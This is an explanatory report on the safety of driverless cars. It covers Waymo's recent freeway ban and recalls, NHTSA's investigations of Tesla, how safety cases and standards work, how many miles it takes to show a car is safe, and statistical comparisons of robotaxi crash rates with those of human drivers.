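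On November 5 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were driving in front of traffic to slow it down, a maneuver called a traffic break. Associated Press (2026) reports that video of the second incident spread widely on social media.

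California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the latest incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo said the construction zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets.

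The order covers both testing and passenger service, but only for driverless cars. Waymo told CBS News it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The ban has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

The Los Angeles Times counts this as Waymo's second freeway pause, after the one in May. Including the April restrictions, Waymo had cut back its freeway driving over construction zones three times in seven months. The entries near Burlingame came nineteen weeks after Waymo returned to freeways in June. That gap is only weak evidence that the remedy worked for a while, because public freeway service had also run for about five months, without any remedy, before the first entry named in the recall report.

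### Tesla's supervised system

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, the Level 2 system in private cars, for traffic violations. The supervising driver remains responsible for obeying the law. The investigation, described in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), opened in October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million vehicles. The agency started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with a total of 23 injuries and no deaths. It sorted most of the reports by type:

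| What the car allegedly did | Crash reports | Complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through a red light, or misread or failed to stay stopped at one | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entered or tried to enter opposing lanes | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn lane, or turned from a lane for going straight | 4 | 6 | 1 |

The rows overlap because some complaints allege several violations. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car apparently stopped completely, then drove into the intersection while the light was still red. Since the car stopped, it had presumably detected the signal, so the error may have come afterward, perhaps because the car reacted to a green light for another lane. That is a guess, but it would fit the long-standing difficulty of matching each signal to its lane.

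Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. The agency hasn't said how, or whether the change also helps at similar intersections.

By December 3, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, compares the 62 complaints with the 58 incidents in October, but 14 of those incidents came from sources other than complaints, so complaints alone rose from 44 to 62. The increase may reflect publicity as well as more violations, since drivers who read about an investigation are more likely to report their own experiences.

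NHTSA also asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each month with the system on and with it off, which would make it possible to calculate a rate. Tesla got an extra five weeks to answer, until February 23, 2026, after telling the agency that it had to review thousands of records by hand, CBT News reports. Outsiders have little chance of producing a reliable count if even the manufacturer has to search its records by hand. In March, according to Electrek, the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the stage before an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. NHTSA opened a separate engineering analysis that month, but it concerns poor visibility, not traffic violations.

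These counts can't be compared with Waymo's, because a supervising driver prevents some violations. Suppose the system attempts an illegal maneuver once every 5,000 miles and drivers stop 98 percent of those attempts. At these hypothetical rates, the cars would break the law once every 250,000 miles, and the same software would do so 50 times as often without a driver. So a low violation rate under supervision is weak evidence of how the software would do alone. NHTSA is therefore asking whether the system gives drivers enough warning and time to intervene.

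### Tesla's robotaxis in school zones

On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which have no supervising driver, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. It opened a separate review of them on October 9. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, three of them from social media videos, with no crashes or injuries. The agency estimates that the petition concerns 1,000 vehicles, including both Model Y cars and Cybercabs.

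*NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA has 120 days from receiving a petition to grant or deny it, so a decision is due around January 21, 2027. NHTSA will open a defect investigation only if it grants the petition. Lambert also suspects that the estimate of 1,000 vehicles comes from Texas registrations, which would overstate the number in service.

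Three videos aren't enough to show how common the problem is. But the allegation is plausible, because a school zone's lower limit often applies only at certain hours or while a light is flashing. A car with the right limit on its map can still speed if it doesn't detect the light or uses the wrong timetable. A few miles per hour can determine whether a car stops before it reaches a child, as in Santa Monica.

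### Why a fix may not hold

In its filings, Waymo explains the faults behind its recalls but not the violations that followed, so any account of why the fixes fell short is partly inference.

A car may recognize a hazard in some forms and miss it in others. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past signs at closed ramps, and the company responded by improving how they handle freeway closures. A month later, its cars in the Bay Area had to recognize a line of cones beside a lane that was still open. People understand that both the signs and the cones mean "keep out", but a perception network has to learn this from examples. A list of planned closures helps only if the road crew closes the listed lane at the listed time. The cars near Burlingame may have met another arrangement of signs and cones, but the DMV hasn't given enough detail to tell.

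A fix can also be too narrow by design. The June software improved the car's response to emergency vehicles when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. No account of the traffic break on Interstate 280 mentions construction. If there was none, the improvement would not have applied, even though the car again had to give way to officials controlling the road.

Both of Waymo's recalls also involved one rule outranking another. In one, keeping out of a bus's way took priority over staying stopped for it. In the other, avoiding other hazards took priority over staying out of a construction zone. Correcting the order of one pair of rules leaves the other pairs unchanged. The roughly 15 rules in nuTonomy's software form about 105 pairs, and a full rulebook of 200 would form 19,900. Most pairs will never conflict, but engineers can't easily tell in advance which ones will.

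The school bus fault arose because engineers had changed the software's predictions, not its priorities. After the change, the software more often predicted that a bus was waiting for the car to move. A later update could bring back an old violation in the same way, without touching the code that fixed it. Engineers therefore have to repeat their school bus tests even after changes that seem unrelated, and after any retraining of an end-to-end network.

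A stronger response to one danger can create another. If a car brakes sharply whenever it sees cones on a freeway, it will sometimes brake for cones that a crew has left on the shoulder, and the driver behind may hit it. Raising the threshold for braking would again mean fewer false alarms but more missed hazards. Waymo's remedy is to slow the car when it may be in a construction zone. This is a sensible compromise, but the car will still be moving among workers if the software doesn't find a way out.

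Sometimes a violation recurs after a fix because it has a different cause. Waymo's November update corrected how the car judged whether it was blocking a school bus, so it couldn't prevent violations caused by a remote assistant's wrong answer. The public sees a Waymo passing a school bus both times and reasonably concludes that the fix failed, but an engineer would see two separate faults, the second of which existed before the update.

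Testing can hide all of these problems. After an incident, engineers typically recreate it in simulation and change the software until the simulated car behaves correctly. Suppose the software mishandles 5 percent of possible construction layouts, and engineers fix it for the 13 cases from April and May. The new version will pass all 13 tests, but if the fix works only for very similar layouts, the software will still mishandle close to 5 percent of the others.

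Engineers can guard against this by testing the fix on layouts they didn't use to develop it. They need many, because software that fails on 5 percent of layouts has a 36 percent chance of passing 20 new ones in a row and a 5 percent chance of passing 60. The layouts also have to differ, so seven cars entering the same closure would count as one test. Waymo says it validated the school bus correction before releasing it, and the first cars received it six days after the decision to deploy it. The filing doesn't include the number of new situations used in the validation.

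## How can a developer show that the car is safe enough?

A developer has to decide whether to release new driving software before anyone knows how it will perform over millions of miles. Deaths are too rare for a short test to measure how often they will occur, and software that passes every test may still fail in situations the engineers didn't think to test, as Waymo's repeated violations suggest. Developers therefore combine evidence from sources including engineering analysis, simulation, track tests and the record of earlier software. They set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

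### Broken parts, bad designs and attacks

A car can be dangerous because something in it fails, because it works as designed and the design is inadequate, or because someone attacks it.

ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers failures, such as a broken camera cable or a bug that makes the braking software depart from its design. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains how carmakers apply it. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily people could still control the car. The rating determines how much protection the hazard needs. The question of control is hard to apply to a robotaxi because it has no driver inside to take over.

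Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car with flawless hardware and software can still crash if its logic leads to an unsafe decision. ISO 21448 covers this kind of danger, which can come from an incomplete specification or from the limits of the sensors. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following a bus with a joint in the middle. The car's software detected both halves but tracked only the front one, and the car hit the back of the bus. Under ISO 21448, engineers search for conditions that trigger such behavior and try to reduce the number of dangerous situations they don't yet know about.

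A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks. An attacker might break into the wireless link between the car and its remote staff, or might fool the car without touching its computers. Manas and colleagues note that subtle changes to an image can make a neural network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. That attack exploits a weakness in the design rather than a failed part, so the security team can't fix it alone.

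### When there is no code to trace

ISO 26262 relies on traceability. Engineers start from a safety goal, derive requirements from it, and link each requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it. This works well for a rule such as "brake if the gap is shorter than *d*", but it is hard to apply to "detect pedestrians" because a learned network has no particular code to link to, and nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like.

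The training examples replace the missing description, so a gap in them is in effect a gap in the specification. Koopman and Widen warn that if the examples include too few people in yellow clothing, the network may not recognize a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. A test set with the same gap won't reveal the problem.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It extends the two older ISO standards to learned components. Developers have to set requirements for their data sets, check the data against them, argue that the remaining errors are acceptable, and keep monitoring the system after release. A developer who lists clothing colors among the requirements will find that yellow is missing, but the specification can't ensure that anyone thinks to list them. Standards in this field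 are still changing. Ladkin (2025), in *Waymo cars coming to London*, mentions "a furious amount of work" on the successor to another ISO document.

### A safety case for a left turn

Carmakers used to make their case for safety largely by collecting the documents that standards require. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) explains that this is no longer enough for automated driving, and that international rules require a safety argument before type approval, the official clearance of a vehicle model. The top claim is usually that the system is "acceptably safe". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which follows British defense policy, says this typically includes showing that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

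Suppose a developer wants to show that its cars can safely make unprotected left turns, which cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow, on city streets with limits up to 40 mph. The turn takes 5 seconds, and the developer wants a margin of 1.5 seconds before the next oncoming vehicle arrives. A speeding driver at 55 mph covers 160 meters in those 6.5 seconds, so the car has to detect vehicles at least that far away. A small, invented safety case might look like this:

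| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects oncoming vehicles 160 meters away | 50,000 recorded approaches by day, at night and in rain | A truck waiting to turn the other way may hide a motorcycle |
| It turns only when it will have the 1.5-second margin | 300,000 simulated turns without a violation | Simulated drivers never speed up to beat a turning car |
| It yields to people on the crosswalk it turns into | Track tests with dummies, and road recordings | No test included someone on an electric scooter |
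| If a computer fails during the turn, the car still clears the intersection | Engineers switched off computers on a real car | One power supply feeds both the main and the backup computer |

The developer argues that these claims support the top one because a turn goes wrong only if the car misses a vehicle, misjudges a gap, hits someone on the far side, or breaks down halfway. A reviewer should question that reasoning too. It leaves out attacks, for example, so the developer needs a fifth claim.

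The hidden motorcycle raises a serious doubt because more evidence of the same kind won't remove it. If the cars had a clear view in all 50,000 recordings, another 50,000 like them wouldn't show what happens when the view is blocked. The developer could instead make the car wait or creep forward until it can see 160 meters of every oncoming lane, and then test that behavior. This would raise a new doubt, because the car would wait longer and might block the street. The developer might then route its cars around the worst intersections.

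### UL 4600 and Waymo's release criteria

UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, is built around the safety case. It lists many things a developer should consider but does not prescribe one design or test. As Koopman and Widen explain, it leaves the developer to define what "safe" means and to argue that the car meets that definition. This flexibility suits a new technology, but it also lets a developer choose a definition that is easy to meet.

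UL 4600 also strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. Under ISO 26262, engineers usually check that no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. If a car had 1,000 hazards that each killed someone once in a billion hours of driving, each might look negligible, but together they would kill someone once in a million hours.

UL 4600 requires developers to track safety performance indicators after release. These are measurements that show whether the safety argument still holds. In the left-turn case, the developer could count how often an oncoming driver has to brake for the turning car. If the safety case assumed that this happens once in 10,000 turns and it happens five times as often, the argument no longer holds, even if nobody has crashed.

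Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry has no consensus on how to establish that a car is ready. Its own published account is unusually detailed. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, set out the company's approach to safety cases, and Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria it reviews before approving a release:

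| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, inadequate design and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model of an attentive human |
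| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human rates |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving, and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Violations per mile, or successes per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Behavior near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new kinds appear |
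| Conservative severity estimates | Each bug, judged by the worst harm it could plausibly do |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks on time |
| Field safety | New dangers on the road, which may require suspending service |

Under its criterion on traffic rules, Waymo estimates the violation rates that outsiders lack, at least for the rules it considers most important. But Favarò and colleagues give no target for any of the twelve criteria. They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure and then on minimum figures. Until that happens, readers can't tell which results would stop a release.

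The specialist responsible for each method reports on the release, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also approve a release with conditions, such as no driving in denser fog, installation on a few cars first, a cap on the fleet's total mileage, or fewer miles in a city the company knows less well. These conditions are sensible because they limit the harm if the prediction is wrong.

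The board makes an overall judgment from the twelve results without using a formula. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked releases in the past. The process can miss problems. Three months after they described it, Waymo began installing the release that caused cars to drive past stopped school buses. The company presumably reviewed that release against some version of these criteria.

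### Who checks the argument?

The people who write a safety case usually want the car on the road, so an outsider should check their reasoning. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) tells regulators to ask whether a developer's safety case has passed an audit by qualified independent auditors.

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case program and its remote assistance. The auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff and observed the remote assistance operation for several days. By Waymo's account, they found that the safety case program met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for safety cases, and the recommendations of an industry consortium, and that remote assistance followed the consortium's recommended practice. A year earlier, Waymo (2024) announced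 that TÜV SÜD had confirmed its program for working with emergency responders.

These audits mainly covered procedures, and a company can follow good procedures and still reach a wrong conclusion. A month after the 2025 announcement, the San Francisco power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff. Waymo's procedures may well have matched the industry's recommendations, but that evidently didn't ensure enough capacity for a citywide emergency.

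Koopman argues in *Independence and Safety* that a review is independent only if the reviewers are competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular answer. ISO 26262 grades independence by how separate the reviewer is from the people who did the work, and the highest grade requires someone from outside their department. Koopman considers this insufficient because a reviewer in another department may hold stock options that will be worthless if the launch slips. UL 4600 requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and to have taken no part in the engineering. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit their independence.

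Waymo keeps the writers of its safety case separate from the people who run the tests, and has another internal reviewer look for bias. Favarò and colleagues say this separation helps find doubts that could defeat a claim. It probably does, but everyone involved still works for Waymo. Koopman also asks what happens when the reviewers object, since management can ignore a review that has no power to stop a release.

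### How many miles would be enough?

The most obvious way to prove that a car is safe is to drive it a long way and count the deaths. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−*rn*)

This equals 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. So if nobody dies in *n* miles, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

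NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* reports that 1.10 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States that year. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to 294 million miles. In 2025, the rate was also lower in the first half than over the full year, so the 2026 figure may still rise.

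A single death greatly increases the number of miles the fleet needs to pass the test. To meet the 2025 rate, it needs 431 million miles with one death and 572 million with two. The test counts every death in a crash that involves one of the cars, whoever caused it.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND. Using the 2013 rate of 1.09, they got 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. To estimate the rate to within 20 percent, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "simply drive their way to safety".

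The RSS paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gives different figures:

| Source | What the miles should show | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| Kalra and Paddock | No worse than human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million |
| Kalra and Paddock | The fatality rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | As safe as human drivers | 30 million |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | 1,000 times safer than human drivers | 30 billion |

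The two estimates of the miles needed to show that a car matches human drivers differ by a factor of about nine, for two reasons. First, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume one death per million hours at 30 mph, or 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, which is three times the rate RAND used. Second, they stop after the distance in which one death would be expected. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 37 percent chance of covering that distance without a death, so 95 percent confidence takes three times as many miles. They present 30 million miles as a minimum, and RAND's figure is the better guide. At the 2025 death rate, showing that a car is 1,000 times safer than a human driver would take 273 billion miles.

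RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show a smaller improvement of 20 percent, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). That paper criticizes the use of the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The criticism is correct in general but doesn't change this figure much, because a fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers would still have about 43 deaths in 5 billion miles.

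Fleets have grown far larger than RAND envisioned. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that Waymo might need 20 years without a death to show it was no worse than an average driver. The company was giving 50,000 rides a week at the time and now gives ten times as many. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 270 million by early October 2026. That is about the distance the zero-death test requires, but the cars drove those miles after release, on roads shared with the public.

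### What a software update does to the evidence

Those 270 million miles also came from many versions of the software. At Waymo's average 2026 pace of about 11 million miles a month, a single version would need two years to complete the zero-death test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing one line of planning code means starting again, because the change may have introduced a new fault.

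That is too strict if it means discarding everything learned from earlier versions. An update that changes how the car parks gives little reason to doubt earlier evidence about its brakes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reliability researcher's reply to the RAND argument, suggests asking how much the driving adds to the confidence a developer already had. Nobody would put a car on the road without other reasons to think it safe.

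Suppose those reasons make a developer 90 percent sure that its software is ten times safer than the average driver, with a 10 percent chance that it is three times more dangerous. If the fleet then drives 100 million miles without a death, the chance that the software is dangerous drops to:

(0.10 × e^(−3.3)) / (0.10 × e^(−3.3) + 0.90 × e^(−0.11)) = 0.005

The fleet has driven barely a third of the distance RAND's test requires, but the remaining doubt is only half a percent. If the developer then releases an update that has a 5 percent chance of making the software that dangerous, the doubt rises back above 5 percent. The developer can reduce it only with evidence about the update, not with the miles already driven.

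The weak point is the initial 90 percent confidence, which depends on the quality of the safety case. An overconfident developer will stay overconfident for a long time, because even a car three times as dangerous as the average driver would go 30 million miles between deaths on average.

Waymo's process resembles this reasoning, though it doesn't use a single formula. Its reviewers combine tests of the new release with road data from older versions that behave similarly, and how much they rely on the old data depends on what has changed. After the launch, staff check whether the cars perform as predicted. The school bus release shows how hard it is to judge what has changed.

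### Scenario tests, simulation and proof

Developers can get evidence about an update faster by counting events that are more common than deaths. One such event is a disengagement, in which a safety driver takes over from the software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a company can keep the count low by testing on easy roads, and that the crashes safety drivers prevent may have little to do with the rare crashes that kill people.

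Scenario tests deal with the problem of easy roads by deliberately putting the car in difficult situations. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) describes a method of selecting a sample of scenarios, scoring the outcomes, and comparing the likelihood and severity of failures with limits on tolerable risk. Waymo sorts its collision avoidance scenarios into groups. In each scenario, it scores the car as better than, the same as, or worse than the model human, based on whether the car crashes and how badly someone would be hurt. Each group has its own passing score, so good results with other cars can't make up for bad results with cyclists.

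Scenario tests have the same weakness as testing a fix only on past incidents, because the car may do worse in situations that weren't tested. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a program does well on the examples it was trained on but badly on new ones.

Simulation can supply the miles. The 300,000 simulated left turns in the invented safety case would take a fleet months and a data center perhaps a day. By the 3/*n* rule, these turns show that the car violates its margin less than once in 100,000 turns, but only in the simulator. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that proving a simulator realistic is as hard as proving the car safe. Suppose a simulator perfectly predicts the crash rate of the current software, but an update then makes the car very rarely do something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator's driver models were built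 without data on this behavior, so they may not react as people would, and the simulator would then miss the crashes.

This is a good reason to distrust a crash rate that comes only from simulation. It matters less when engineers use a simulator to find faults, because they can check a suspicious result on a track. Waymo's predicted collision rate combines real collisions with simulated versions of real near misses, which keeps the simulations closer to real events.

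Formal proof covers every case within its assumptions, including cases nobody thought of. The RSS proof about following distances, for example, assumes that the positions of the other cars are known. Proving something about the network that detects those cars is much harder. Manas and colleagues note that exact verification of systems combining neural networks with logical rules is NP-hard, so the computing time can grow explosively with the size of the system. Researchers therefore use approximations. In one method, they replace each number in an image with a small range and calculate the range of possible outputs. If "stop sign" has the highest score throughout, no change within those limits can make the network misclassify the sign. This guarantee doesn't cover much larger changes, such as mud across half the sign.

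Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose avoiding the huge test mileage by proving that the planner's logic is correct and testing perception separately on recorded data. If two perception systems fail independently, each once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. The developer can check each system with about 100,000 hours of recordings, instead of the billions of hours needed to test the whole car.

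The saving depends almost entirely on the two systems failing independently. If just 1 percent of one system's failures also affect the other, for example because fog blinds both, they will fail together once in about 3 million hours, roughly 300 times as often as if their failures were independent. A developer using this argument has to look for shared causes of failure, which again means testing in fog, glare and heavy rain.

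### What counts as safe enough?

People disagree about which standard this evidence should meet. The most familiar is that the cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, which engineers call a positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen observe that Waymo and Cruise made this their main public message.

The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers. Potter reports that 39,254 people died on US roads in 2024, 11,904 of them in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver. Without those crashes, there would have been 30 percent fewer deaths. If sober drivers do nearly all the driving, a car that is 20 percent safer than average is more dangerous than a typical sober driver. A passenger who switches to such a car from a taxi with a careful driver is at greater risk.

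A developer can instead compare the car with a careful driver, as Waymo does in its collision avoidance tests. This standard is more demanding, but someone has to decide how the careful driver behaves. In the Santa Monica case, the comparison with Waymo's model driver tested the car's reactions better than its caution.

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where "unreasonable" depends on what society considers morally acceptable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that European and United Nations rules for automated driving use the same idea and take human driving as the baseline. The review finds it unclear how developers should handle anything that accident totals leave out. In the United States, NHTSA can demand a recall for a dangerous pattern of behavior without first determining whether the fleet is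 safer overall than human drivers. This is why Waymo was held accountable for passing school buses even though no child was hurt.

Koopman and Widen want a broader definition of safety. They imagine cars that halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. For example, if 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians died before, 10 occupants and 40 pedestrians might die afterwards. Pedestrians would face more risk even though they gain nothing from the rides. They also mention that 11 of the San Francisco fire department's 74 reports of robotaxi incidents came from the Tenderloin, a small and poor district.

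They propose treating safety as a set of constraints that a car must meet. One might limit total risk, another might limit the risk to pedestrians, and a third might require the car to leave the traffic lane when a fire truck approaches. A car that rolled through stop signs would be unacceptable even if a study found that this prevented rear-end crashes. Elsewhere, Koopman predicts that the public will judge robotaxis incident by incident, whatever the overall statistics show.

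Favarò and colleagues reply that choosing between overall statistics and behavior in single events is a "false choice", and that Waymo uses both. Their list largely supports this, since it has separate criteria for vulnerable road users, traffic rules and stranded cars. The two sides still disagree about what should happen when one result is bad. Under Koopman and Widen's definition, a car that breaks any constraint isn't acceptably safe. Waymo's Safety Board weighs all the results together, and the public can't see what it accepts as safe enough.

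If the imaginary cars really halved road deaths, a strict constraint that kept them off the road until pedestrians were no worse off would result in more deaths among vehicle occupants. Developers can often avoid this trade-off between the two groups by changing the car, for example by making it drive more slowly near pedestrians, and a constraint gives them a reason to do so.

Constraints for particular groups are also very hard to check by counting deaths. Cyclists accounted for 1,148 of the 36,640 US road deaths in 2025. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would have to drive about 8.7 billion miles without killing a cyclist to show that robotaxis are no more dangerous to cyclists than human drivers are. A regulator could instead limit how closely and how fast the cars may pass a cyclist, and could tell from a large fleet's logs within weeks whether they comply.

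## Do driverless cars crash less than human drivers?

Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets in the same areas. Other operators publish too little for outsiders to calculate a reliable rate.

On its safety data page, Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The 270 million miles reported in October were apparently this June total. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week by then. At that rate, it had probably passed 300 million by October.

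| Crashes in which | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Anyone reported an injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| A pedestrian was injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| A cyclist was injured | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| A motorcyclist was injured | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The rows overlap, and they include crashes that other people caused. The first three pairs of counts follow from Waymo's published rates and differences.

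The improvement depends heavily on the type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. They would have had 169 rear-end injury crashes, and Waymo had 88, nearly half its total. A car has much less control over an inattentive driver behind it than over whether it runs a red light.

### How to build a human benchmark

Waymo's method comes from a series of peer-reviewed studies, several of them led by Kristofer Kusano, who oversees the company's safety data research. The first compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) notes that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

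A human benchmark needs crash counts and mileage from roads comparable to those the driverless cars use. Waymo's researchers use police records and traffic estimates from the counties where its cars operate, and they leave out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. They also adjust for where in a county the cars drive. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20 percent of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8 crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi fleet does 70 percent of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8.

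The researchers then have to count vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the vehicle rate. On November 16, 2026, an oncoming car hit a Waymo in Phoenix and pushed it into another Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. This crash adds two to Waymo's count, although both of its cars were stopped.

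A fair comparison also requires crash records for driverless cars and human drivers that count the same kinds of events. Operators of driverless cars have had to report contacts so minor that a human driver would never call the police. In 41 percent of the vehicle collisions Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. Injuries and airbag deployments are better outcomes to compare because both sets of records usually include them.

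The federal government estimates that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to police, so Waymo's researchers divide the recorded human rate by 0.68. They don't adjust the rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, since they have no estimate of underreporting for airbag crashes. That probably biases those comparisons slightly against Waymo.

### From counts to a confidence interval

For crashes with any injury, the comparison works like this:

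- Waymo's rate is 183 / 271.3 = 0.67 per million miles.
- The human rate is 1,024 / 271.3 = 3.77 per million miles.
- The rate ratio is 0.67 / 3.77 = 0.18, or 82 percent fewer crashes.

Waymo could have had a few more or fewer crashes by luck. If crashes are independent, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio *R*, based on *k* crashes, is:

*R* × e^(±1.96/√*k*)

With *k* = 183, the interval runs from 0.155 to 0.207, so the reduction is between 79 and 85 percent. The calculation treats the human rate as exact, which adds little error because people drove billions of miles in these areas.

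The approximation fails for the serious crashes because there were only three. The exact method for small counts gives a range of 0.62 to 8.77 crashes, which is 85 to 99 percent below the 58 expected.

These intervals account for chance but not for mistakes in the benchmark. Without the benchmark's correction for unreported injuries, the estimate for human drivers would fall from 1,024 injury crashes to about 696, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74 percent fewer. The count of serious crashes may also be too low, because Waymo confirms each one from a police report and lists the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Even if the true count were ten, the reduction would still be 83 percent.

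### Checks by outsiders

Waymo supplies its own mileage data and writes its own crash reports. Skeptics told the Los Angeles Times that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents (*L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, 2026). Waymo replies that federal rules require the reports, that NHTSA can investigate inconsistencies, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis.

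Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by insurers, did their own analysis in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22 percent of 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer than human drivers. They had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

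The comparison probably makes Waymo look a little worse than it should, because it counts Waymo crashes that a person would have to report but only the human crashes that people did report. It also relies on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions, so it isn't completely independent. Jang found that a language model reading such descriptions tended to adopt the operator's version. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model recognized this in only 7.

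The two analyses differ most in San Francisco. IIHS found 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes there, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the gap. If officers in San Francisco record few minor crashes, the human rate will look too low. The IIHS count also includes crashes that damage only property, and Waymo's cars may be better at avoiding more harmful crashes. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's cars crashed 4 percent more often than human drivers, but the sample was small.

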